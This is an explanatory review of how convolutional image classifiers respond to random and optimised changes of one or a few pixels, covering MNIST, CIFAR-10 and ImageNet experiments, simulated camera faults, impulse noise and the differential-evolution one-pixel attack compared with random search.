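# Random and optimised few-pixel changes to the input of convolutional image classifiers

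## What it means for a classifier to withstand a few altered pixels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A convolutional neural network computes the label by sliding small filters over the picture. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) write in *Image Classification with CNNs* that these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Another design, the transformer, has since taken over, but the early experiments on few-pixel changes all used convolutional networks.

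A convolutional image classifier usually gives the same label after a random colour change to one or a few pixels. A search program that uses the network's outputs to choose the pixels and colours often finds a change that produces a wrong label. Researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to either kind of change, so a network can be robust in the first sense but not the second, even on the same photograph.

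### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe a small network for pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high, or 3,072 numbers. Its first layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights, for example 5×5 pixels by 3 colours, or 75 weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products. Repeating this across the whole picture gives a grid of sums, which are high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter.

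Twelve filters give twelve such grids. The next step replaces every negative number with zero. A pooling step then shrinks each grid from 32×32 to 16×16, commonly by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. A final layer takes weighted sums of the remaining numbers and outputs ten scores, one per class. Larger networks repeat the filtering and pooling many times. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the scores agree with the labels of a large set of example pictures.

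One altered pixel enters the computation only through the patches that contain it. For a 5×5 filter that moves one pixel at a time, that is at most 25 patches. The effect on the label depends on what all the later layers do with the sums computed from those patches.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual vocabulary for a classifier's output. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest number.

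The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this definition and counts an error exactly when the margin falls below zero. Some papers, including *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), subtract the other way round, so an error gives a value of zero or more. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 6.2 for "cat", 5.0 for "dog" and less for every other class, so the margin is 1.2. If a new pixel colour lowers "cat" to 5.5 and raises "dog" to 5.6, the margin is −0.1 and the label is wrong. A different colour might reduce the margin to 0.05 without changing the label. Someone who checked only the labels would not see how close that second change came to causing an error.

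### The pictures

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. Results on one dataset cannot be assumed to hold on another, partly because a single pixel makes up a much larger share of a small image than of a large one.

| Collection | Content | Pixels per image | Share of one pixel | Possible one-pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 10 classes | 28×28 = 784 | 0.13% | about 200,000 |
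| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour, 10 classes | 32×32 = 1,024 | 0.098% | about 17 billion |
| ImageNet | photographs, colour, 1,000 classes | about 224×224 = 50,176 | 0.002% | about 840 billion |

The last column assumes 8-bit images, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A grey pixel has 255 alternative values and a colour pixel has almost 16.8 million. On MNIST, a computer can try every one-pixel change to an image. Doing the same for one CIFAR-10 image takes a lot of computation, and trying every two-pixel change is infeasible because there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ of them.

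In their tests for *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) found that single pixels mattered less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the blank background that fills most of each MNIST image. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so researchers crop or resize them first, and the exact input size varies a little between networks. For ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan altered 50 pixels at a time, which is almost the same share of the image as one pixel on CIFAR-10, just under 0.1%.

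### Counting pixels and measuring size

A few-pixel change alters at most k pixels, each of which may take any valid colour. The number k is the pixel budget. The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ, so a change fits the budget if the L0 distance between the original and altered images is at most k. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that L0 measures how many pixels changed, not how much they changed.

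Two other distances are more common in the wider literature, and both measure the size of a change. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows every pixel to change, as long as no value changes by more than the limit.

L0 distance can rank two changes in the opposite order from L2 and L-infinity distance. In an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures, which is the maximum for L-infinity. Brightening all 784 pixels by 1/255 gives an L0 distance of 784, but an L2 distance of 0.11 and an L-infinity distance of 0.004. So a network that withstands every change within a small L-infinity limit may still fail when one pixel turns white, and a network that withstands any single-pixel change may fail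 when many pixels change slightly.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses geometry to compare a limit on the L2 size of a change with a limit on the number of pixels changed. Every possible grey image with three pixels is a point in a cube. An L2 limit allows a small ball around the original point. A one-pixel budget allows three lines through that point, one per pixel, which extend past the ball to the faces of the cube. A two-pixel budget allows three planes through the point, which also extend to the faces.

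The limits on pixel values matter because the layers of a network mostly multiply and add, so a value of a million in one pixel could outweigh the contribution of all the others. No image file can hold such a value, and an error produced that way is little evidence of how the network handles real pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the usual remedy, which is to clip every value back into the valid range. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, however, replaced the values of a pixel with numbers as large as 100 after normalisation (a rescaling that puts the values around zero), and they warn that the results may lie outside the range of real images. Their counts at the high settings therefore measure something different from counts made with valid colours only.

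### Where the question came from

Early research studied changes to every pixel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimiser to search for the smallest L2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping all values between 0 and 1. They found one for every image they tried, often too faint to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On two small, non-convolutional MNIST networks, optimised distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes in harmful directions add up while random changes mostly cancel. Their fast method changes every pixel by the same small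 amount in its harmful direction, and it raised the error rate of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 87%. Altering a single pixel leaves very little to add up, and Su and colleagues took their own results as a sign that the accumulation of many small changes may not be needed to explain the errors.

### What the searcher has access to

A white-box attack uses the inside of the network, especially its gradient, which gives how fast the margin rises or falls as each pixel value changes. Carlini and Wagner assume this kind of access. They call the assumption realistic as well as cautious, since an attacker without it can often train a substitute network and transfer the attack to the original. The gradient is less reliable for few-pixel changes than for faint ones, because it describes the slope only at a pixel's current colour. A single allowed pixel change "is not small", as *Propose with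 the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts it, and can take a pixel from black to white.

A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs, and it matters which outputs are available. The simple random procedure of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan needs only the label. Their more refined search also uses the probability of the true class, and the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues needs probabilities too. Probabilities show whether a change that left the label the same came close to altering it or had no effect, which labels alone do not show.

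Attacks also differ in whether they must produce one particular wrong label (targeted) or can succeed with any wrong label (untargeted). On the same images and with the same budget, a perfect untargeted search would succeed at least as often as a perfect targeted one, so their success rates should not be compared directly.

### Four questions about one classifier

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) separates two questions about robustness that are often confused: whether any harmful change exists, and how likely a random change is to be harmful. Pixel experiments need two further distinctions, because many count pixels or count images after repeated tries.

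One way to measure robustness is to estimate how often a random change causes an error. The experimenter draws a pixel and a colour at random, without consulting the classifier, then checks the label and repeats. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines an image's robustness in this sense as the probability that a draw causes no error. This probability is meaningful only if the method of drawing is stated. For example, drawing evenly from all 16.8 million colours usually causes fewer errors than drawing from the eight extremes, such as black, white or pure red. Even after 1,000 draws without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that no finite number of samples can verify that the rate is below a given limit.

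Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if altering it alone makes the network misclassify the image. If the recolouring rule gives each pixel exactly one replacement colour, the share of critical pixels equals the chance that recolouring a random pixel causes an error. If the rule permits any colour, the two can differ greatly. For example, if every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image had exactly one colour that caused an error, all 1,024 pixels would be critical, but changing a random pixel to a random colour would cause an error only about once in 17 million tries.

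Robustness can also be measured by whether any of many random tries causes an error. A single run of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's procedure gives both the share of tried pixels that were critical and whether there was at least one. Trying more pixels raises the chance of finding at least one critical pixel but does not tend to raise the share. Keeping whichever try works is a weak form of optimisation, even though each try is random.

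The last question is whether any change within the budget causes an error. A single harmful change shows that one does, but ruling out errors requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. A failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing, and a stronger one may still succeed. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper limit on robustness and proofs as giving a lower one.

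*PRBench* (2025) argues that many applications need only a risk below some acceptable level and can tolerate a few harmful changes. That seems right for a faulty sensor, provided the assumed random draws resemble the actual faults. But a low risk under random changes does not protect against a person who is looking for a harmful one.

Suppose, for example, that 0.1% of all one-pixel changes to a certain CIFAR-10 image cause an error. One random change is then harmless 99.9% of the time. The chance that 1,000 independent tries include at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 5,000 tries it is above 99%. A perfect search always finds an error, because roughly 17 million of the possible changes are harmful. The 0.1% rate does not determine the number of critical pixels. The harmful changes could all be in two pixels, one of which causes an error in every colour, or they could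 be spread over all 1,024 pixels, with one colour in a thousand causing an error at each.

The average effect of one random change does not predict how well a search will do unless one also knows how the harmful changes are distributed over the images. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over a test set. If every image has a rate of 0.1%, then 1,000 random tries per image break about 63% of the images, and a perfect search breaks all of them. If instead 99% of the images have no harmful one-pixel change, and a tenth of all changes are harmful in the remaining 1%, the average is still 0.1%, but neither 1,000 tries nor a perfect search breaks more than 1% of the images.

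Attack studies usually report either the success rate or robust accuracy. The success rate is the share of tested images for which the attack causes an error. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both with and without the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Many studies test only images that the network originally classified correctly, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. If a network labels 95% of images correctly and an attack causes errors on 40% of those, the success rate is 40% and the robust accuracy is 57%.

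## How often an unoptimised pixel change causes an error

The simplest way to test a classifier is to recolour pixels without optimising the changes and count the wrong labels. Researchers have changed one pixel, a few pixels, every pixel in turn, and a tenth or more of the image at once. The reported share of pixels that can cause an error when changed alone ranges from about 0.05% to 80%. Most of this variation comes from differences in the networks, the images and the colours allowed.

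### Simulated camera faults

Single elements of a camera's sensor can fail, which changes pixels without any optimisation. Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, simulated three such faults. A dead pixel is black, a hot pixel is white in their simulation, and a stuck pixel has a random colour. They altered one to five randomly placed pixels, ran the whole test set through a convolutional network, and repeated each setting 25 times. Their MNIST network labelled 97.4% of the unaltered digits correctly, and their CIFAR-10 network labelled 86.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

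On MNIST, hot pixels lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points and stuck pixels by about 30, while dead pixels had hardly any effect. Hot pixels were also the most harmful fault on CIFAR-10, but they lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. The harmful faults lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to their number, by about 9 points per hot pixel on MNIST and little more than 1 on CIFAR-10. The results for two altered pixels are consistent with this, with losses of at most 19 points on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10.

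Cavey and colleagues attribute the difference to the black background of the digits. Most pixels in an MNIST image are already black, so a dead pixel usually changes nothing. But a white dot on the empty background makes some filters respond much as they would to the end of a pen stroke. Pooling then keeps that response as the largest number in its block, since the filters have nothing else there to respond to. In a photograph, the same block probably holds several large numbers from fur or leaves, so the response to one white pixel may not be the largest.

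This account is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the background from the other differences between the two networks. A second test is consistent with it. When Cavey and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise (variance 0.05) to every pixel, accuracy fell to about 18% on MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10. So the MNIST network was fragile in general, not only to white dots.

Real sensor faults are milder than the simulated ones. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of methods for dating digital photographs, reports that hot pixels are the most common defect and that five earlier studies found no pixel that had completely stopped responding to light. A real hot pixel adds an unwanted signal that grows with exposure time and the camera's ISO setting. Most defects never turn a pixel pure white, and in one study only 2–3% of the defective pixels were fully saturated at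 ISO 1600. *FixPix* (2023) notes that defects are permanent and build up as a sensor ages.

Resizing further weakens the effect of a faulty sensor pixel. If software shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 32×32 by averaging, each final pixel blends nearly 12,000 sensor pixels, so one faulty pixel barely changes the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how networks respond to changed pixels than of how often camera faults cause errors.

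### One random pixel at a time

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wanted to know how common critical pixels are. Their procedure, called RandAdv, starts from an image that the network labels correctly, with colour values already normalised so that dark values are negative and bright ones positive. It then runs as follows:

1. Pick one pixel at random.
2. Replace each of its colour values with p if the value is positive and with −p if it is negative, where p is a number fixed in advance.
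3. Run the altered image through the network, and add one to a counter if the label is wrong.
4. Go back to the original image and repeat until the allowed number of tries runs out.

The counter divided by the number of tries estimates the share of critical pixels. If the counter is above zero, at least one of the pixel changes tried made the classifier misclassify the image.

RandAdv was tested on 1,000 images from each dataset, with up to half as many tries per image as the image has pixels, or 512 for CIFAR-10. It can pick the same pixel twice, so 512 tries reach only about 400 of the 1,024 pixels. This does not bias the estimated share, but an image with a single critical pixel has about a 61% chance of being counted as unbroken.

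With p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels tried on CIFAR-10 were critical. This is the only critical-pixel rate in the paper's text, and readers could easily mistake it for the rate for ordinary pixel changes. Under the usual normalisation for CIFAR-10, however, valid colour values run from about −2 to 2, so a value of 100 is about fifty times the limit. In a 5×5 filter with weights of similar size, it outweighs the other 24 values combined. The 80% rate therefore measures how often a network fails when one pixel has far more influence than its neighbours.

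Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also ran the procedure with p set to 1, 5 and 10. Of the four settings, only p = 1 is within the valid range just described. At that setting, they found that changing a single random pixel sometimes changed the predicted class, from automobile to truck in one picture and from cat to dog in another. Critical pixels, and images with at least one of them, became more common as p grew. The rate at p = 1, which is the one that applies to real images, is therefore well below 80%.

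In the RandAdv experiments, single pixels mattered less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Cavey and colleagues later saw the reverse with white pixels, though both teams point to the black background as the reason. The recolouring rule probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Black is the lowest value in an MNIST image, so it is negative after normalisation, and RandAdv replaces it with −p. A background pixel therefore stays black or becomes "blacker than black". RandAdv never puts a white dot on a black background, which is the change that did the most damage in the camera simulation.

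STL-10, a collection of 96×96 photographs, also had fewer critical pixels than CIFAR-10. The authors suggest that one pixel matters less in a larger picture, and for ImageNet they recoloured 50 random pixels at once. They called a group of 50 a critical set if recolouring it led to a wrong label, and allowed 5,000 tries per image. Critical sets again became more common as p grew, and the authors judge that relatively small values of p were enough to produce errors.

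The ImageNet experiments used larger values of p than those on small images. But the ImageNet networks came with their own normalisation, so a larger p does not necessarily mean an impossible colour, and the settings are not comparable between datasets. A 224×224 image has around 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 50 pixels, so 5,000 failed tries are very weak evidence that no critical set exists.

How often an unoptimised pixel change causes an error also depends on the network. The ImageNet networks in these experiments mislabelled between 46% and 59% of unaltered pictures, about twice the error rate of later, better networks. The experiments applied RandAdv only to pictures that the network classified correctly, but networks this weak probably got many of them right by a narrow margin.

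### Every pixel in turn

Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, replaced sampling with a complete count on MNIST. They gave every pixel of every test image each of the 256 grey values in turn, which makes about two billion versions of the 10,000 images in the test set. The work took 15 to 18 seconds per image on a graphics processor, or around two days per network. They tested three convolutional networks:

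| Convolutional layers | Filter size | Ordinary error rate | Images with at least one label-changing pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3×3 | 0.22% | 2.16% |
| 5 | 5×5 | 0.27% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 7×7 | 0.33% | 0.96% |

The most accurate network was also the one whose labels were easiest to change, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern. The search counts any change of label, so the 216 images that make up the 2.16% may include some of the 22 that the network mislabelled before any pixel was changed.

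For the other 98% or 99% of the images the search amounts to a certificate: no one-pixel change of any shade alters the label.

In the weakest of Nam and Kil's networks, the worst choice of pixel and shade changes the label of only 2.16% of the digits. In the camera simulation, one randomly placed white pixel lowered the accuracy of Cavey and colleagues' network by about 9 percentage points on the same test set. A random pixel cannot do more harm than the worst one, so a random white pixel harms Cavey and colleagues' network at least four times as much as Nam and Kil's. A black background therefore does not by itself make a network vulnerable to white pixels. The more vulnerable network also made almost twelve times as many errors on unmodified digits, and narrow margins may explain both weaknesses.

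### Counting images and counting pixels

The 2.16% is the share of images with at least one vulnerable pixel. Nam and Kil also tabulate 3,949 vulnerable pixels by position. Even if all of them belong to a single network, they make up only 0.05% of the 7.84 million pixels in the test set. Setting a random pixel to a random shade is even less likely to change the label, so the same network can be vulnerable on about 2% of images but make an error on less than 0.05% of random pixel changes.

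The vulnerable pixels lie close together. Only about 5% of them have no vulnerable neighbour in the same row or column. They are also rare near the edges. The two outermost rings of an MNIST image contain 27% of its pixels but only 4% of the vulnerable ones, while the central 12×12 square contains 18% of the pixels and 44% of the vulnerable ones.

The grey values that cause an error also cluster. In 95% of cases, at least ten consecutive values changed the label. Nam and Kil suggest that a change causes an error once the pixel is brighter or darker than some threshold, and that neighbouring pixels have similar effects because convolutional filters process them together.

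To speed up the search, they tested only every second pixel in each direction, a quarter of the image. They expected this to find about 94.5% of the one-pixel attacks, because so few vulnerable pixels stand alone. For the ten-layer network, the coarse search found a label change in only 167 of the 216 vulnerable images (77%), while a search of every pixel, with the same shortcuts for shades and edges, found one in 214. The images that the coarse search missed must have had few vulnerable pixels, so they add little to a count of pixels even though each counts fully in a count of images.

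Clustering also affects how well random guessing works. If all 3,949 pixels belong to the ten-layer network, a vulnerable image has 18 of them on average, or 2.3% of its pixels. A few hundred random tries should then cause errors on many of the vulnerable images, but no number of tries would cause one on the remaining 98% of the test set.

### A network in which one flip in seven changes the label

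The per-pixel error rate is far higher in *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces* (Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues, 2019), which used an unusual set of images. These were 32×32 black-and-white pictures of elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a rule that computes the next row, in which each new cell depends on the three cells above it. Stacking the successive rows forms a picture. The classifier had to identify which of eleven rules had produced a given picture.

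The researchers used a small convolutional network that another author had designed for this kind of task, with filters two pixels high and three wide to match the reach of the rules. The network labelled 98.8% of 1,375 test images correctly. They then flipped each of the 1,024 pixels of every test image, one at a time, and recorded whether the label changed. It changed for 190,850 flips (13.56%), or about 139 pixels per image.

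Because a pixel in these pictures has only one other possible value, 13.56% is also the probability that a random flip changes the label.

The total does not show how many images were vulnerable. Nearly every pixel could be critical in 187 images and none in the rest, or all 1,375 images could have about 139 critical pixels each. The per-image rate could therefore be anything from 14% to 100%, and comparing the 13.56% with Nam and Kil's 2.16% would be meaningless. The right comparison is with their per-pixel rate of at most 0.05%, which is lower by a factor of about 270 or more.

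Differences between the images probably explain much of that gap. A flipped cell no longer follows from the three cells above it, and three cells below depend on it, so one flip can break the rule in four places. The network's filters may then detect patterns that the true rule never produces but another rule does. A single pixel in a photograph of a cat gives much less information about whether the animal is a cat.

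How often a flip changes the label depends on the classifier as well as the images. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues built a second classifier without a neural network. It compares an image with one reference pattern per class by estimating how much extra information a program would need to turn the pattern into the image. A single flip barely affects that estimate. This classifier was nearly as accurate on the same images, at 98.1%, but only 15,125 flips, about 1% of the pixels, changed its label. The neural network was almost thirteen times as sensitive to a flip.

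### Noise over a large share of the picture

Salt-and-pepper noise turns a chosen share of pixels, selected at random, black or white. Impulse noise is the colour version, in which one colour value of a pixel can jump to its minimum or maximum while the others stay the same. Both are random changes, but they usually alter far more than a few pixels.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes impulse noise as one of 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, a test set with five strengths of each corruption. The benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance, using the mean of P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability of a correct label, over a range of corruptions c chosen without reference to the classifier.

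In the copy of the benchmark's noise functions in the code library YAMLE, the five levels of impulse noise replace 3%, 6%, 9%, 17% and 27% of the colour values in large images, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 7% in images the size of CIFAR-10. The function picks red, green and blue values separately, so the share of pixels affected is higher than the share of values replaced. On a 224×224 photograph, the weakest level affects about 4,400 pixels and the strongest about 30,000. On a CIFAR-10 image, the range is about 30 to 200, so even the weakest level far exceeds a limit of one to five pixels.

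Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much pixel noise it takes to lower accuracy. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which studied a different question, the researchers wanted noise that left accuracy roughly unchanged. They recoloured only 3 pixels per image because they found that salt-and-pepper noise had a very strong effect on accuracy. Two more recent papers tested much heavier noise. *HOLE* (2025) compares ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller ResNet-18 and averaged ten training runs.

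| Source | Network | Altered pixels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavey and colleagues | small convolutional network | 0.5% (5 white pixels) | 86.9% | about 81% |
| *HOLE* | ResNet-50 | 10% (about 100) | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| *HOLE* | vision transformer | 10% (about 100) | 96.0% | 62.0% |
| Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained on clean images | 20% (about 200) | about 93% | about 25% |

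Noise on a tenth of the pixels left ResNet-50 no more accurate than blind guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. ResNet-18 did better under twice as much noise, so none of these figures should be read as a threshold for convolutional networks in general. The transformer lost only a third of its accuracy under the noise that reduced ResNet-50 to guessing, but this is a single comparison, and the transformer was more accurate to begin with.

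Training affects the error rate at least as much as network design does. The same ResNet-18 scored about 91% under the noise when 10–20% of its training images were also noisy, and *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports fewer errors on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning with noise.

Between 2012 and the late 2010s, networks became much better at recognising large, clean photographs but only a little better at coping with scattered false pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich give errors relative to AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They add up a network's error rates over five noise levels, divide by AlexNet's total and multiply by 100. For impulse noise, the early network VGG-11 scores 100, the same as AlexNet, although it makes far fewer errors on clean images (31.0% against 43.5%). ResNet-50 scores 83. Its clean error of 23.9% is 45% lower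 than AlexNet's, but its error under impulse noise is only 17% lower, so the noise added more percentage points of error to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) cites an experiment in which impulse noise at a density of about 14% misled Google's image-recognition service. *KS(conf)* (2018) reports how the confidence of NASNetAlarge, one of the best convolutional networks of its day, changed as the share of random black and white pixels rose from 1% to 100%. Confidence fell until 60% of the pixels were noise, but at 100% it was higher than on the undisturbed photographs, and the network labelled every one of these pure-noise pictures "window screen".

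Newer models are more robust, but published scores often combine all the corruptions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-C. They combined the results for impulse noise with those for 18 other corruptions, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, so their results don't show how many pixels must change to cause an error. Four of the models were transformers of identical design trained on different collections of captioned web images. At the weakest level, the corruptions caused errors on 5% to 10% of the images that these four had labelled correctly. At the strongest level, they caused errors on 30% to 52%.

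## The one-pixel attack compared with random guessing

The random changes described so far ignore the classifier's outputs. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses those outputs to guide its search for a one-pixel change. The final version of their paper, published in 2019, also includes a random search on the same three networks, so the two methods can be compared directly.

### How the search works

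The attack represents each candidate change as five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. To test a candidate, the program recolours the pixel, runs the altered image through the network and reads one class probability, which it uses as the candidate's fitness. The search tried to raise the probability of one chosen wrong class in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, and to lower the probability of the true class on ImageNet.

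The search method is differential evolution, which improves a whole group of candidates together:

1. Create 400 candidates, with positions drawn evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. For each candidate (the parent), create a child by combining three randomly chosen members of the group.
3. Compare each child with its own parent and keep the one with the better fitness.
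4. Repeat for up to 100 generations. Stop early if the chosen class passes 50%, or, on ImageNet, if the true class falls below 5%.

The standard formula for a child is

x_i(g+1) = x_r1(g) + F · (x_r2(g) − x_r3(g)),

where g is the generation, r1, r2 and r3 are the three random members, and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. If the three members have their pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child's pixel is in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. While the candidates are scattered, the differences are large and the children land far apart. Once the candidates gather around a promising pixel and colour, the steps become small.

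Su and colleagues print a plus sign where the standard formula has a minus, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, the child in the example would be in column 27, and the average column number would double with each round of children, soon pushing them off the image. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), a follow-up on five-pixel changes, prints the same sum but describes it in words as a difference.

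Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average, depending on the network, so the search tested roughly one in a million of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. On ImageNet the average was 25,600 evaluations, or one in 34 million of the possible changes.

These ratios make the search look more selective than it is, because most of the possible changes are near-duplicates. In *AESOP*'s full count of MNIST changes, harmful grey values usually came in runs of ten or more. If one test could cover ten neighbouring values of each colour, a CIFAR-10 image would need about 17 million tests instead of 17 billion. The changes that worked were also large, moving each colour value by an average of 123 to 158 steps out of a possible 255.

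### Success rates on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks. The all convolutional network shrinks its grids mainly by moving some filters two pixels at a time, with little pooling. Network in Network places 1×1 filters between larger ones. VGG16 stacks 13 layers of 3×3 filters. They tested each network on two sets of images:

| | All convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
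|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Kaggle images, one chosen wrong class | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle images, any wrong class | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Original test images, one chosen wrong class | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original test images, any wrong class | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

For the Kaggle images, the "any wrong class" rate is the share of images for which at least one of nine separate searches, one for each wrong class, succeeds. If the searches succeeded independently, at least one would succeed for 82% to 91% of the images. The actual rates are lower, so the successes cluster on certain vulnerable images. In one extreme case, changing a single pixel could make the classifier assign a picture of a dog to any of the other nine classes.

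Some pairs of classes are much easier to confuse than others. Images of cats were often misclassified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. In the original test images, ships were often misclassified as airplanes, but the reverse was much rarer. Su and colleagues suggest that these patterns depend on how close a class's images lie to the boundary with another class, and on the shape of that boundary.

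The attack succeeded on about two to three times as many of the Kaggle images as of the original ones. Kaggle is a website for machine-learning competitions. According to the dataset card *CIFAR 10*, only 10,000 of the 300,000 images in its CIFAR-10 test set count towards a competitor's score, and the other 290,000 are junk images added to discourage cheating. Su and colleagues noticed that some images were rotated, clipped or blurred, and that some already contained a few bad pixels. They drew 500 images at random for each network, so each sample would include only about 17 scored images.

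The two experiments also counted success differently. The Kaggle sample included images that the network had misclassified before the attack, and the network's own prediction apparently served as the true label. If so, a changed label counted as a success even when it corrected a mistake. On the original test set, Su and colleagues used only correctly classified images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later study with the same search settings, uses the same stricter rule.

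Su and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the original images to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence there. This is reasonable, since a larger margin is harder for one pixel to overcome. But they also slightly altered two of the networks and, at least for the targeted attacks, reduced the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations. They justify the smaller search by noting that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early, yet the averages they report correspond to 31 to 50 generations. Part of the drop may therefore come from a weaker search.

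On the original images, Su and colleagues measured the "any wrong class" rate both directly and by deriving it from targeted attacks. The results differed by about 3 percentage points at most, so the choice of method does not explain the drop.

### ImageNet and low confidence

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, which was 57.26% accurate. Altering one pixel changed the label of 16.04% of 150 test images, or about 24. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 23%.

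A larger repetition gave nearly the same result. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) ran differential evolution on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 40,000 evaluations. It succeeded on 15.4% of the images.

An older figure of 41.22% comes from the February 2018 version of the paper, for which Su and colleagues used 600 validation images. It is close to AlexNet's ordinary error rate of 42.74%. The older count may have included images that were already misclassified, which would explain the similarity, but this is conjecture. The final version also describes more careful preparation of the images, which Su and colleagues warn can affect the success rate.

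Successful attacks on AlexNet changed the label but gave the winning wrong class an average probability of only 22.91%, compared with 65% to 79% on the Kaggle images. The 1,000 classes in the ImageNet experiment help to explain the low figure, because one class can win with a small share of the total probability. So does the search method, which only lowered the probability of the true class and did nothing to concentrate the rest on one alternative.

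The final text still mentions a confidence of 5.53% from the 2018 experiment. Su and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that one pixel had made AlexNet's output nearly uniform. But a uniform output over 1,000 classes would give each class a confidence of 0.1%, and 5.53% is about 55 times that.

A network's confidence can also be low before the attack. Roith and colleagues show a picture of a cup of soup that a network labelled "cup" with a probability of 27.1%. Changing two pixels changed the label to "consommé", with a probability of 37.3%, though either label could reasonably apply to the picture.

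### The random baseline

Su and colleagues tested whether differential evolution was necessary by trying random changes on Kaggle images. Each try gave one random pixel a random colour, and the attack on an image counted as successful if any try changed the classifier's label for it.

| Network | Random search | Differential evolution | Error rate per try, if 100 tries | Error rate per try, if 80,000 tries |
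|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 49.70% | 68.71% | 0.69% | 1 in 116,000 |
| Network in Network | 41.72% | 72.85% | 0.54% | 1 in 148,000 |
| VGG16 | 15.57% | 63.53% | 0.17% | 1 in 473,000 |

The last two columns are calculations that assume every image is equally vulnerable. There are two because the description of the experiment is inconsistent. Su and colleagues write that the random search made 100 tries per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. The two numbers would agree if the search made 100 rounds of 800 tries, to match 100 generations of 400 parents and 400 children, but the text describes each of the 100 repetitions as a change to a single pixel.

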